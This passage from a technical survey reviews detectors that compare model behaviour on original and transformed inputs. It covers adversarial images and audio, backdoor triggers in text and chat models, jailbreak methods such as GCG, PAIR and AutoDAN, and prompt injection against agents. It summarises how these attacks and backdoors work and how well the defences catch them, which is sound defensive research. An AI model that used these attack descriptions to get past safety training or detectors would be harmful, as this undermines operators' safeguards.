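Each attack's detection rate is based on a few dozen images, so small differences mean little, but the gap between FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attacks is too large to be due to chance. Surprisingly, on CIFAR-10 the check caught only about a fifth of the images from FGSM, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, and nearly all of those from the Carlini-Wagner attacks, the strongest then available. A companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), argues that the Carlini-Wagner attacks are easy to undo because they change the image as little as possible.

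Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escape detection because they make larger changes. Their measurements fit this explanation for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, the check caught at least 98% of the examples made by the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the change to any one pixel. BIM's changes were smaller on average than that attack's, so something other than size must explain the BIM result.

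A transformation that works on one kind of image can be useless on another. Rounding every pixel to black or white barely affects a handwritten digit, and on MNIST it alone caught 90% of the attacks. The same rounding leaves a color photograph with only eight colors. On CIFAR-10 it changed harmless images so much that the threshold rose to 1.9997, almost the maximum possible score, and the check caught only 1.3% of attacks. Even on MNIST, rounding missed almost half of the Carlini-Wagner attacks that change few pixels. Median smoothing caught most of these, which is why the combination of the two transformations did better overall.

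On MNIST, the classifier still misread about half of the JSMA digits after their pixels were rounded to black and white. But the check caught every JSMA image that had originally fooled the classifier, because the check's threshold was so low that even a slight shift in the prediction was enough to flag an image.

On ImageNet, the false positive rate exceeded the 5% target because the threshold came from only about 450 harmless images and didn't carry over exactly to new ones. With a stricter target, the check catches fewer attacks. To compare feature squeezing with MagNet, a similar detector that cleans up the image with a trained neural network, Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing then caught 79% of the successful attacks on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, while MagNet caught 96% and 50%. These lower detection rates are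 closer to what an operator would see, since a service that handles mostly harmless images could hardly tolerate false alarms on 5% of them.

The classifier's quality also matters. In the companion paper, Xu and colleagues used only median smoothing with a 2×2-pixel window and tested it against 6,000 Carlini-Wagner images per dataset. On MNIST the AUROC was 0.995, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell to 0.871, and catching 95% of the attacks meant flagging 20.3% of the harmless images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR-10 classifier, which was right only 78.3% of the time and so gave unstable predictions for many ordinary images. The later experiments support this explanation. With a classifier that was 94.8% accurate, the same filter caught at least 98% of the attacks for nearly every Carlini-Wagner variant, while flagging about 5% of harmless images.

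### Speech

A speech recognizer turns a recording into text, so a check can compare the transcripts of the raw and the transformed audio. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, measured the difference with the character error rate:

$$\text{CER}(a,b) = \frac{\text{EditDistance}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcript into the other.

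One of their recordings contains a person saying "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about". After an attacker added a faint disturbance, the recognizer transcribed it as "browse to evil dot com". Three of the five transformations recovered the original sentence with a few letters missing or wrong, and a fourth recovered its beginning and end but garbled the middle. The fifth, a filter, produced "srown to withe cot gom". Turning the attacker's command into this output takes 10 edits, and both strings have 22 characters, so the score is about 0.45, a large disagreement even though the filter failed to repair the transcript.

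The transformations were:

- lowering the sampling rate from 16 kHz to 6 kHz and interpolating back to the original rate;
- rounding the amplitude of the wave to 6 bits;
- filtering, which weakens very low and very high frequencies;
- converting the sound to a Mel spectrogram, a compressed record of how loud each band of pitch is over time, and rebuilding a waveform from it;
- linear predictive coding, which describes speech by the settings of a simple model of the vocal tract and then resynthesizes it.

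Hussain and colleagues ran four attacks on the first 100 clips from the test set of Common Voice, a public collection of English recordings. Three of the attacks were targeted, meaning they made the recognizer output a phrase of the attacker's choice. The AUROC against these three was 0.99 or 1.00 for every transformation, except that it was 0.93 for amplitude rounding against an attack designed to survive room acoustics.

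The fourth attack, a single disturbance that garbles the transcript of almost any recording, was harder to detect, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.97. The Mel spectrogram did best. A targeted attack replaces the sentence with an unrelated one, so undoing it changes almost every character. This attack only garbles the sentence, so parts of it may survive in both transcripts, which lowers the score.

The scores might be worse in use, for two reasons. First, Hussain and colleagues chose the strength of four of the transformations by searching for the settings that best detected one of the targeted attacks, whereas setting the feature squeezing threshold required no attacks. Second, 100 harmless clips are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with no false positives among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

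In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) instead left the audio unchanged and compared the transcripts from several speech recognizers. Their system, MVP-EARS, detected adversarial audio with 99.88% accuracy because attacks at the time rarely fooled two recognizers at once.

### Word substitutions in text

An attacker can fool a text classifier by replacing words with synonyms. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) noticed that these attacks tend to choose uncommon words. In one attack on film reviews from the IMDb dataset, the original words were typically about 16 times as frequent in the training data as their replacements. This suggested a transformation meant to undo the attack by replacing rare words with common ones.

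The check considers every word whose frequency lies below a limit $\delta$. It gathers the word's synonyms and the words closest to it in a standard map of word meanings, and substitutes the most frequent of them if that one is more common than the original. Let $X$ be the text, $X'$ the rewritten text and $y$ the class that the model predicts for $X$. The alarm goes off when

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma.$$

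Unlike the L1 score, this measures a change in one direction only. A rise in confidence after the substitution never raises the alarm.

The paper works through the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier rated positive with 99.9% confidence. An attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the rating became negative with 56.3% confidence. Both new words are rare, so the check replaced them, and in this case it happened to restore the originals. The rating returned to positive at 99.9%, so confidence in negative, the class predicted for the attacked sentence, fell from 0.563 to about 0.001, a difference of 0.562.

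Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that the check flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts, but they tuned $\delta$ on examples of a simple substitution attack. They compared the check with DISP, a detector that uses two trained language models to find suspicious words and guess the originals. They scored both methods by F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the detection rate) and precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks).

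With RoBERTa, then a strong language model, as the classifier, frequency-guided substitution scored between 82.3% and 91.4% on the four attacks on IMDb, and DISP scored between 73.6% and 89.0%. The results were closer on SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. Frequency-guided substitution scored between 67.7% and 80.3% there, and DISP scored between 67.7% and 76.3%, though DISP did better against random substitutions. A short sentence gives any method less information, because one replaced word can be most of the evidence for the sentiment.

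These F1 scores come from test sets with equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts. The false positive rate was 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2, so on ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. The substitutions changed RoBERTa's overall accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews by only 0.2 points but lowered its confidence enough to flag almost one in ten of them, so a transformation that barely affects accuracy can still cause many false alarms.

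The method also depends on the attacks' tendency to replace words with rarer ones. In a preliminary test, Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to words as common as the ones they replaced. This weakened the attacks considerably because they had fewer synonyms to choose from, but the paper does not establish how well the check detects the attacks that still succeed.

### Backdoor triggers in text

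A backdoor trigger has to work on many texts without attracting attention, so it normally adds nothing to their meaning. *ParaFuzz*, which flags a text if a paraphrase changes its label, relies on this. If a meaningless token such as "cf" produced the label, a paraphrase will probably drop the token, and the classifier will then assign the label that fits the content.

The results depend heavily on the paraphraser's prompt. When the researchers just asked ChatGPT to rephrase a text, it swapped a few words for synonyms and kept the rest, including the trigger. They therefore searched for a better prompt with fuzzing, a software testing method that changes inputs at random and keeps the changes that reveal new behavior.

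The search needs poisoned texts to practice on, but the defender doesn't know the trigger. The researchers used an existing tool to search for a string that pushes clean texts into the attacker's class, and added this substitute trigger to a validation set. The search then repeated three steps:

1. Pick the prompt with the best F1 so far at telling the poisoned validation texts from the clean ones.
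2. Have ChatGPT write variations of it. Every prompt begins "Paraphrase these sentences and make them", and only the ending changes.
3. Keep a variation if it raises the best F1 or if it disarms a poisoned text that no earlier prompt had disarmed.

The third step keeps the search from settling on prompts that handle only the easy cases. The successful endings ask for a marked change of style. For instance, "Gossiping like a school girl" removed a trigger that consisted of biblical style, because gossip has no archaic words or solemn sentence structure.

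The table compares the results with those of the best of three earlier detectors, STRIP, RAP and ONION. ONION deletes words one at a time to find those that a language model rates as out of place. The first row gives averages over 24 backdoored classifiers.

| Trigger | Texts | *ParaFuzz* precision | *ParaFuzz* recall | *ParaFuzz* F1 | Best earlier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters, words or phrases | Amazon reviews | 94.0% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.6% (ONION) |
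| One word with an altered internal representation | IMDb | 96.7% | 90.3% | 93.4% | 94.2% (ONION) |
| Writing style | SST-2 | 91.1% | 88.2% | 89.6% | 57.7% (ONION) |
| Sentence structure | News articles | 94.3% | 66.0% | 77.6% | 11.2% (STRIP) |

When the trigger is a word that stands out, deleting suspicious words works about as well as paraphrasing. Paraphrasing has its clearest advantage when the trigger is spread over the whole text. It does worst on Hidden Killer, an attack whose trigger is a sentence pattern in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the subject and verb. A paraphraser can replace every word and leave that pattern in place, and the check missed a third of these texts.

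Paraphrasing can also preserve an inserted trigger by working it into the meaning of the text. One poisoned review began with the phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", which ChatGPT turned into a remark that the book was mostly for fixing your conscience.

*ParaFuzz* doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other numbers. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned texts, a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 87.6% mean that about 5% or 6% of clean texts changed their label after paraphrase. The comparison also somewhat favors the paper's own method, because each detector had only 20 clean texts for calibration on the Amazon reviews, and *ParaFuzz* attributes much of RAP's poor performance to setting thresholds from so few texts.

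### Comparing generated text

Translation and chat systems have no fixed list of labels, so a check has to decide whether two different outputs mean the same thing. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) did this two years before ParaFuzz. It gave the system a text and its paraphrase, then compared the outputs with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning.

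Comparing the outputs for raw and transformed inputs worked for translation, where two inputs with the same meaning should lead to similar outputs. On a large English-German dataset, the check caught 98% of inputs with an inserted trigger word and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones. In dialogue it caught 93% but raised false alarms on 18%, because the same remark can have many good replies. For example, the researchers' dialogue model answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?", though neither question had been tampered with.

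Their remedy was to compare how well each output fits its own input. They trained a second model on clean data to run in reverse, estimating the probability $p(x \mid y)$ of an input $x$ given the output $y$. For a paraphrase $x'$ with output $y'$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|x|}\,\bigl|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\bigr|,$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the input. "David" and "John" both fit a question about a name, so the two probabilities are similar and the score stays low. An insult that a trigger has produced doesn't fit the question, and the score rises. For inserted triggers in dialogue, this reduced false alarms from 18% to 2% while raising detection to 97%.

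The hardest case was an attack with no separate trigger, in which the attacker trains the model to misbehave on certain ordinary sentences. A paraphrase can remove only the exact wording of such a sentence. In dialogue, comparing outputs caught 69% of these sentences with 28% false alarms, and the reverse model caught 86% with 17% false alarms. All the tests used heavily poisoned models, with one poisoned training example for every two clean ones. Sun and colleagues found that one for every hundred was enough to make the attacks on translation work, so the detection rates may not hold for an attacker who poisons fewer examples.

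### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparison checks for backdoors address models that write text. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which examines the reasons a classifier gives for its answers, lists BBCaL (2024) as a closely related method. BBCaL tests whether a prediction stays the same across a series of altered inputs. Three other recent detectors make comparisons without paraphrasing.

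*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is about chat models with a backdoor that switches off their refusals. Such a model complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger, so its output varies with the request. But STRIP works only if the trigger forces the same prediction whatever else the input contains.

The BEAT detector uses a probe, a harmful request chosen by the defender that the model reliably refuses. It sends the model the probe alone several times, then sends it again with the user's input attached, and compares the responses. The model keeps refusing the probe when the input lacks the trigger, even if the input is harmful, but starts answering the probe when the input contains the trigger.

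To score the change, BEAT takes roughly the first ten words of each answer, converts them to vectors and calculates the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. Its average AUROC was above 0.996 across eight kinds of backdoor and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo). Refusals resemble one another, so the check largely avoids the problem that Sun and colleagues found in dialogue. However, it detects only triggers that affect refusals, so it would miss a backdoor that inserted a security flaw into requested code but left refusals intact.

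The newest detector, UNMASK, protects masked diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, hide each token of the prompt in turn and measure how much the predicted answer changes, using KL divergence averaged over the answer positions that change most. This measure alone would flag many harmless prompts, because hiding "Paris" in a question about Paris also changes the answer.

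UNMASK therefore weights the change by how poorly the token fits its surroundings. Let $c$ be the probability that the model gives the hidden token when it sees the rest of the prompt, $m$ the probability when the entire prompt is hidden, and $I$ the change in the answer. The token's suspicion score is

$$\frac{m}{m+c} \times I.$$

In an invented example, a content word that the context makes much more likely has $c = 0.20$ and $m = 0.01$, so its weight is about 0.05. A trigger word that the context makes less likely has $c = 0.001$ and $m = 0.004$, so its weight is 0.8. If hiding either word changes the answer equally, the trigger scores about 17 times as high. The system flags a prompt if its highest-scoring token exceeds a threshold calibrated on clean prompts.

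Across 40 combinations of settings, with two attacks and four models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. The best of seven older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison caught 54.8%. Those methods were designed for models that write in order, so the gap doesn't show that UNMASK's approach would beat them on such models. Unlike BEAT, UNMASK also needs direct access to the model's probabilities.

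Like MVP-EARS, *SpecGuard* (2026) keeps the input the same and changes the model. Many services speed up a large model with a small draft model that proposes the next tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. A trigger shifts the large model's behavior but not a clean draft model's, so the acceptance rate changes. The service already runs both models, so the comparison needs no extra model computation.

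Apart from a few side tests, all these detection rates come from attacks that researchers built to fool a model on the raw input, with no preference for ones that would also fool it on the transformed version. The experiments therefore show that known attacks and harmless inputs get different scores, but not how many attacks fool the model on both versions or how hard it would be for an adaptive attacker to produce one.

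## Experiments on prompts sent to chat models

Unlike image and sentiment classifiers, chat models can refuse a request, and a disagreement check can use that refusal as a signal. If a small change to a prompt turns a helpful answer into a refusal, the original wording may have got past the model's safety training. Researchers first used this effect to repair prompts and later to flag suspicious ones.

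### Paraphrasing the prompt before the model answers

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran an early test of paraphrasing as a way to repair adversarial prompts in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They appended a 20-token GCG string to harmful requests. ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt, and three small open chat models answered only the paraphrases. The table shows attack success rates.

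| Model | With the GCG string | With the GCG string, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's gains on Guanaco and Vicuna. On Alpaca, it lowered the attack's success rate only to 88%, and that small drop came from ChatGPT, the paraphraser, which sometimes recognized a harmful request and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack, so a disagreement alarm would also fail because the model would comply with both versions.

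To measure how much paraphrasing degrades ordinary answers, Jain and colleagues also paraphrased harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. This may explain part of the drop. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only prompts that a separate detector has flagged, so that a false alarm lowers the quality of an answer instead of blocking it.

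The defense never compares the model's answers to the raw and paraphrased prompts, but the Vicuna results suggest how many attacks a comparison could have caught. Paraphrasing reduced successful attacks from 74 to 5, and no attack that had failed on the raw prompt succeeded after paraphrasing, so the outcome changed for 69 of the 74 (93%). As in most studies of repair, there is no figure for how often the outcome changed on harmless prompts.

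### JailGuard: comparing the responses to altered copies

JailGuard, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, compares the responses to $N$ altered copies of a prompt, eight by default. Each response becomes a vector $V_i$, the average of standard vectors for its words. The similarity of two responses is the cosine $S_{ij} = V_i \cdot V_j / (\|V_i\|\,\|V_j\|)$. Dividing row $i$ of the resulting $N \times N$ matrix by its sum gives the distribution $Q_i$, and the KL divergence between two rows is

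$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

The alarm goes off if any $D_{ij}$ reaches the threshold of 0.02.

In an invented example with three copies, a jailbreak still works on the first two, and the model refuses the third. The two harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.60 to the refusal:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 & 0.60 \\ 0.95 & 1 & 0.60 \\ 0.60 & 0.60 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

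The first row adds up to 2.55 and becomes (0.392, 0.373, 0.235). The third adds up to 2.20 and becomes (0.273, 0.273, 0.455). The divergence of the first row from the third is

$$0.392\log\tfrac{0.392}{0.273} + 0.373\log\tfrac{0.373}{0.273} + 0.235\log\tfrac{0.235}{0.455} \approx 0.10,$$

which is five times the threshold. The first two rows differ by only about 0.001. A single outlier is enough for an alarm, and in this example the alarm goes off once the outlier's similarity to the other two falls to about 0.80.

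If all three responses had a similarity of 0.95 to one another, every divergence would be about 0.001 and the prompt would pass. Three refusals can easily be that similar, so JailGuard needs its separate rule for prompts whose copies all lead to refusals. It identifies refusals using a list of refusal phrases.

### How JailGuard performed

Zhang and colleagues collected 11,000 inputs covering 15 types of attack. The text set contains 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 harmless prompts, and the image set contains 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the image inputs correctly.

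JailGuard also raised many false alarms. It passed 86.17% of the harmless text prompts, a false positive rate of 13.8%. For images, the published precision and recall imply a rate of about 21%. If one text prompt in a thousand were an attack, JailGuard would raise about 160 false alarms for each attack it caught.

The choice of transformation affected both error rates. In the table, the false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

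| Transformation | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Targeted insertion of mask symbols | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Back-translation | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Synonym replacement | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Default mixture | 86.1% | 13.8% |

Many role-play jailbreaks repeat the name and rules of an invented character. Targeted insertion uses this repetition by finding the three sentences with the most frequent words and inserting mask symbols there at five times the usual rate. The default mixture uses targeted insertion for about half of the copies, and random punctuation and back-translation for about a quarter each.

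Zhang and colleagues also tested whether comparing the content of responses works better than counting refusals. They kept the same altered copies but replaced the divergence calculation with SmoothLLM's vote, which looks for refusal phrases. The detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%, and the false positive rate fell to about 5%. The vote missed many prompt injections because a model doesn't refuse when an injection fails. For example, if a message tells a spam filter to answer "not spam" and an alteration breaks that instruction, the filter judges the message as usual.

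Comparing content also causes false alarms on open-ended requests. One harmless prompt asked for names for a friendly Telegram group, and the model can suggest new names each time it gets the same prompt. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with their dialogue model. JailGuard doesn't measure how much the answers vary when the raw prompt is repeated, so it can't separate this ordinary variation from the effect of its alterations.

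The missed attacks include borderline requests that the model treats as harmless in every version. In one, a user who claims to be writing a story asks how a character could carry valuables across a border without attracting attention.

Using more copies raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, since each copy adds more pairs that might differ. Four copies make 6 pairs, and eight make 28. In a test on 1,000 text inputs, going from 2 to 32 copies raised the detection rate from 66% to 100%, but for most transformations accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies. For a harmless question about whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, most answers were nearly identical, but with more copies the model sometimes phrased its answer so differently that the divergence reached 0.11.

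With four copies instead of eight, accuracy was only slightly lower and still above the 76.9% that SmoothLLM reached at its best setting. With eight copies, a check used up to 4,000 tokens and cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices.

The results are hard to apply to new attacks and models for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mixture of transformations using 70% of the data, then reported results on the full set, so most of the test inputs had already influenced the design. They also tested old models from 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 for text and MiniGPT-4 for images.

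In a test on 100 attacks, switching to GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the transformation. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-4o refusing every copy of an attack designed for GPT-3.5, since JailGuard counts such refusals as a detection. The test included no harmless prompts.

### Semantic smoothing: voting over reworded copies

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its random typos with rewordings meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. The system uses the chat model to make ten altered copies of a prompt. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it or change its layout. The user gets a response chosen at random from the majority.

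A small network chooses the rewordings for each prompt. Training rewarded it when the chat model refused a jailbreak or answered a harmless prompt correctly. The table shows results for the chat model Vicuna-13B. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps revising a request until the target complies. AutoDAN improves handwritten jailbreaks by a process modeled on evolution. The attack columns show success rates on 50 harmful requests, using prompts found by attacking the undefended model.

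| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9 |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2 |
| Vote over spelling corrections | 14% | 52% | 50% | 81.9 |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1 |
| Vote over rewordings chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4 |

Summaries disarm more jailbreaks than spelling corrections because they can drop the fictional setting, but they also lose details that honest users care about. The trained network largely avoids this trade-off because it mostly chooses summaries or reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling corrections or tense changes for harmless prompts. This requires telling the two apart, so part of the improvement comes from a trained classifier and not from the vote. The network was trained on GCG and PAIR prompts but not on AutoDAN prompts, so the AutoDAN result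 shows that its choices also work on at least one unfamiliar attack.

The results varied by model. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 92% to 28%, and the AlpacaEval score fell by only 2.4 points. On Llama 2, PAIR's success rate fell from 86% to 24%, but the share of IFEval instructions the model followed also fell, from 44.7% to 31.1%. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case.

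Ji and colleagues also found that rewording doesn't always remove a GCG string. In 83 of 100 cases, Vicuna's paraphrase turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, for example to use a cheerful tone, write in verse or reply in Korean. To test whether these readings were accurate, the team showed people two paraphrases of the same harmful request, made from different GCG strings, along with the model's response to one of the original prompts. People matched the response to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphrase can therefore preserve part of an attack even when the attack looks like nonsense, as happened with one of the triggers in the *ParaFuzz* experiments.

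### DoubtProbe: rebuilding the request from a summary

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, compare two versions of the request itself instead of the model's responses. A language model carries out four tasks:

1. It extracts a structured summary $S$ from the request $Q$, recording the type of task, the user's goal and each main block of content. Its instructions are to preserve unusual strings and code, and not to judge whether the request is safe.
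2. It rebuilds the request from $S$ alone, which gives $\hat{Q}$.
3. It compares $Q$, $S$ and $\hat{Q}$, and blocks the request if important content has disappeared or become vague.
4. In a separate semantic audit, it judges whether the request is harmful.

The system refuses the request if either the comparison or the audit says to block it.

The rebuilding step has no access to $Q$, so it can't restore anything the summary left out. Suppose an attacker scatters a harmful instruction across the lines of a program, and the summary includes only a request to complete some code. The rebuilt request will then be for ordinary code, and the comparison can reveal the gap. DoubtProbe can thus benefit when the extractor fails to understand the disguise. If the extractor records the whole request accurately, nothing is missing and only the audit can catch the attack, so a more capable extractor might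 weaken the signal.

With Qwen2.5-72B as both the target and the defending model, DoubtProbe reduced attack success from 0.293 to 0.100 on JailbreakBench and from 0.152 to 0.001 on CodeAttack, a set of harmful requests hidden in programming tasks. The false positive rate was 2.2% on AlpacaEval and 1.6% on OR-Bench, whose prompts look suspicious but are harmless. The JailbreakBench figure appears to include role-play prompts from another collection, which account for almost all the attacks that still succeeded.

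The reported improvement against CodeAttack depends on an uncertain baseline. The success rate without a defense is given as 15.2%, but the five equally large groups of prompts average about 24%. Prompts that build up the request in a programming structure called a stack succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 13.5% in each of the other groups. With DoubtProbe, success was at most 0.2% in every group.

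Yin and colleagues also tested the comparison and the audit separately. In this table, the second column averages results over nine sets of attacks, and the last column averages results over the two sets of harmless prompts.

| Version | Attack success, average | PAIR | CodeAttack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 23.7% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Comparison only | 10.8% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
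| Audit only | 6.0% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The audit does better than the comparison on average, and the comparison adds nothing against PAIR's fluent prompts. The comparison catches nearly all the CodeAttack prompts that the audit misses, while adding 0.6 points to the false positive rate. But the two parts may not be fully separate. According to the main text, the audit judges the original request directly, but according to the appendix, the auditor also receives the rebuilt request. Some of the full system's benefit could therefore come from the audit making its own comparison.

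When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama-3.1-70B, attack success was similarly low, at 0.101 on JBB and 0.004 on CodeAttack, but the false positive rate on AlpacaEval rose to 6.8%. An operator can't lower that rate by raising a threshold, as they could with feature squeezing, because DoubtProbe gives a verdict and no score.

DoubtProbe increased response time by only 5% because it runs while the chat model writes its answer, which the system holds back until the check finishes. That figure comes from ten prompts and measures waiting time, not the compute used by the four extra model calls.

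### Re-triggering: searching for a change that causes a refusal

In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) search for a small disturbance that makes the chat model refuse a prompt it would otherwise answer. If they find one within a fixed number of attempts, they classify the prompt as a jailbreak. The detector in Tramèr's proof similarly searches near an input for another input that gets a different class. The re-triggering method makes far fewer attempts and counts only changes from an answer to a refusal.

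The disturbance changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. Changing one number in the last token's embedding worked best in preliminary tests. Lin and colleagues scanned strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05 and found a refusal for every jailbreak but for none of the harmless prompts.

Weak disturbances often left the answer unchanged, and strong ones produced gibberish. The strengths that caused refusals were scattered among those that had no effect, so no single strength would work for every prompt.

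Scanning all these strengths is too slow for practical use. Lin and colleagues shortened the search by checking which ordinary token each successful disturbance had moved the embedding closest to. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, three tokens accounted for 90% of cases. The search therefore starts by moving the embedding toward each of a few such anchor tokens in four steps. If the model still doesn't refuse, the search tries random strengths and narrows the range whenever the output turns to gibberish. Finding the anchors for a new model took about 30 hours on one graphics card.

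The next table shows the detection rates on successful jailbreaks and the false positive rates. The random search attack changes a few tokens of a suffix at a time, I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and AutoDAN-Turbo develops its own strategies for writing fluent jailbreaks.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random search | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False positives, AlpacaEval | False positives, IFEval |
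|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 had similarly low false positive rates but caught only 18% to 49% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. GuardReasoner, a guard model that generates reasoning before its verdict, caught 65% to 76% of them but flagged 38% of the AlpacaEval prompts.

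The low false positive rates come from tests on ordinary instructions, which a model has little reason to refuse. A small disturbance might be enough to make a model refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous. OR-Bench contains prompts of this kind, but Lin and colleagues didn't use it.

The search needed an average of 2.7 attempts on Llama 2, 10.5 on Vicuna and 18.0 on Qwen2.5 to reach its final detection rate. A limit of 50 attempts was enough to detect about 90%. But the search stops early only if the model refuses, so a harmless prompt nearly always uses all 50 attempts. A service with mostly harmless traffic would therefore average close to 50 attempts per prompt.

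The method needs access to the model's embeddings, which companies don't provide for closed models. Lin and colleagues worked around this by running the search on an open model, converting the disturbed embeddings into the nearest words, and sending the changed prompts to the closed model. One changed prompt detected 33% of PAIR jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini 2.5. Trying many changed prompts raised these rates to 71% and 83%. The paper gives no false positive rates for this version, although each additional prompt is another chance for a harmless request to get a refusal.

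### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it compares | Additional work per prompt | Cost to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase as a repair | Nothing | One paraphrase | AlpacaEval scores 10–15% lower |
| JailGuard | The content of responses to altered copies | Eight responses, plus any translation | 13.8% flagged for text, about 21% for images |
| Semantic smoothing | Answers and refusals across reworded copies | Ten rewordings, ten responses and ten judgments | AlpacaEval scores 2–9 points lower |
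| DoubtProbe | The request and a version rebuilt from its summary | Four model calls | 1.6–2.2% refused with Qwen, 2.3–6.8% with Llama |
| Re-triggering | The original answer and responses to a disturbed prompt | Usually the full search limit, such as 50 attempts | 0–2% flagged |

JailGuard's false positive rate is high partly because any large difference between two answers can trigger it. Re-triggering counts only refusals, and DoubtProbe's comparison checks only for lost content, so neither flags a prompt just because the model suggests different names for a group chat. These narrower signals also cover fewer attacks. For example, a prompt injection that makes a spam filter give the wrong verdict may never lead to a refusal.

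The papers' tests of older methods are a poor basis for ranking these defenses. Yin and colleagues report that SmoothLLM refused 95% of AlpacaEval prompts, whereas the results of Zhang and colleagues imply a false positive rate of about 6% for its best version on their own harmless prompts. Ji and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 and measured AlpacaEval scores of 78 to 85, which the model could not have reached if it had refused nearly every prompt. The three papers used different models and different ways of recognizing refusals, and these choices can evidently affect a method's score more than the differences between methods do.

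## Experiments on AI agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent works in a loop. It reads the user's request, calls a tool to search an inbox or send money, reads what the tool returns and decides what to do next. Refusals are of little use for detecting a prompt injection in a tool's output, because agents legitimately send emails and payments for their users.

A better clue is whether the agent's action depends on the user's request. An agent should act differently for a user who wants a summary than for one who wants to pay a bill. A defender can test this by replacing the user's request with a neutral one and rerunning the agent on the same material it read before. If the agent still makes the same payment, the instruction to pay came from the material.

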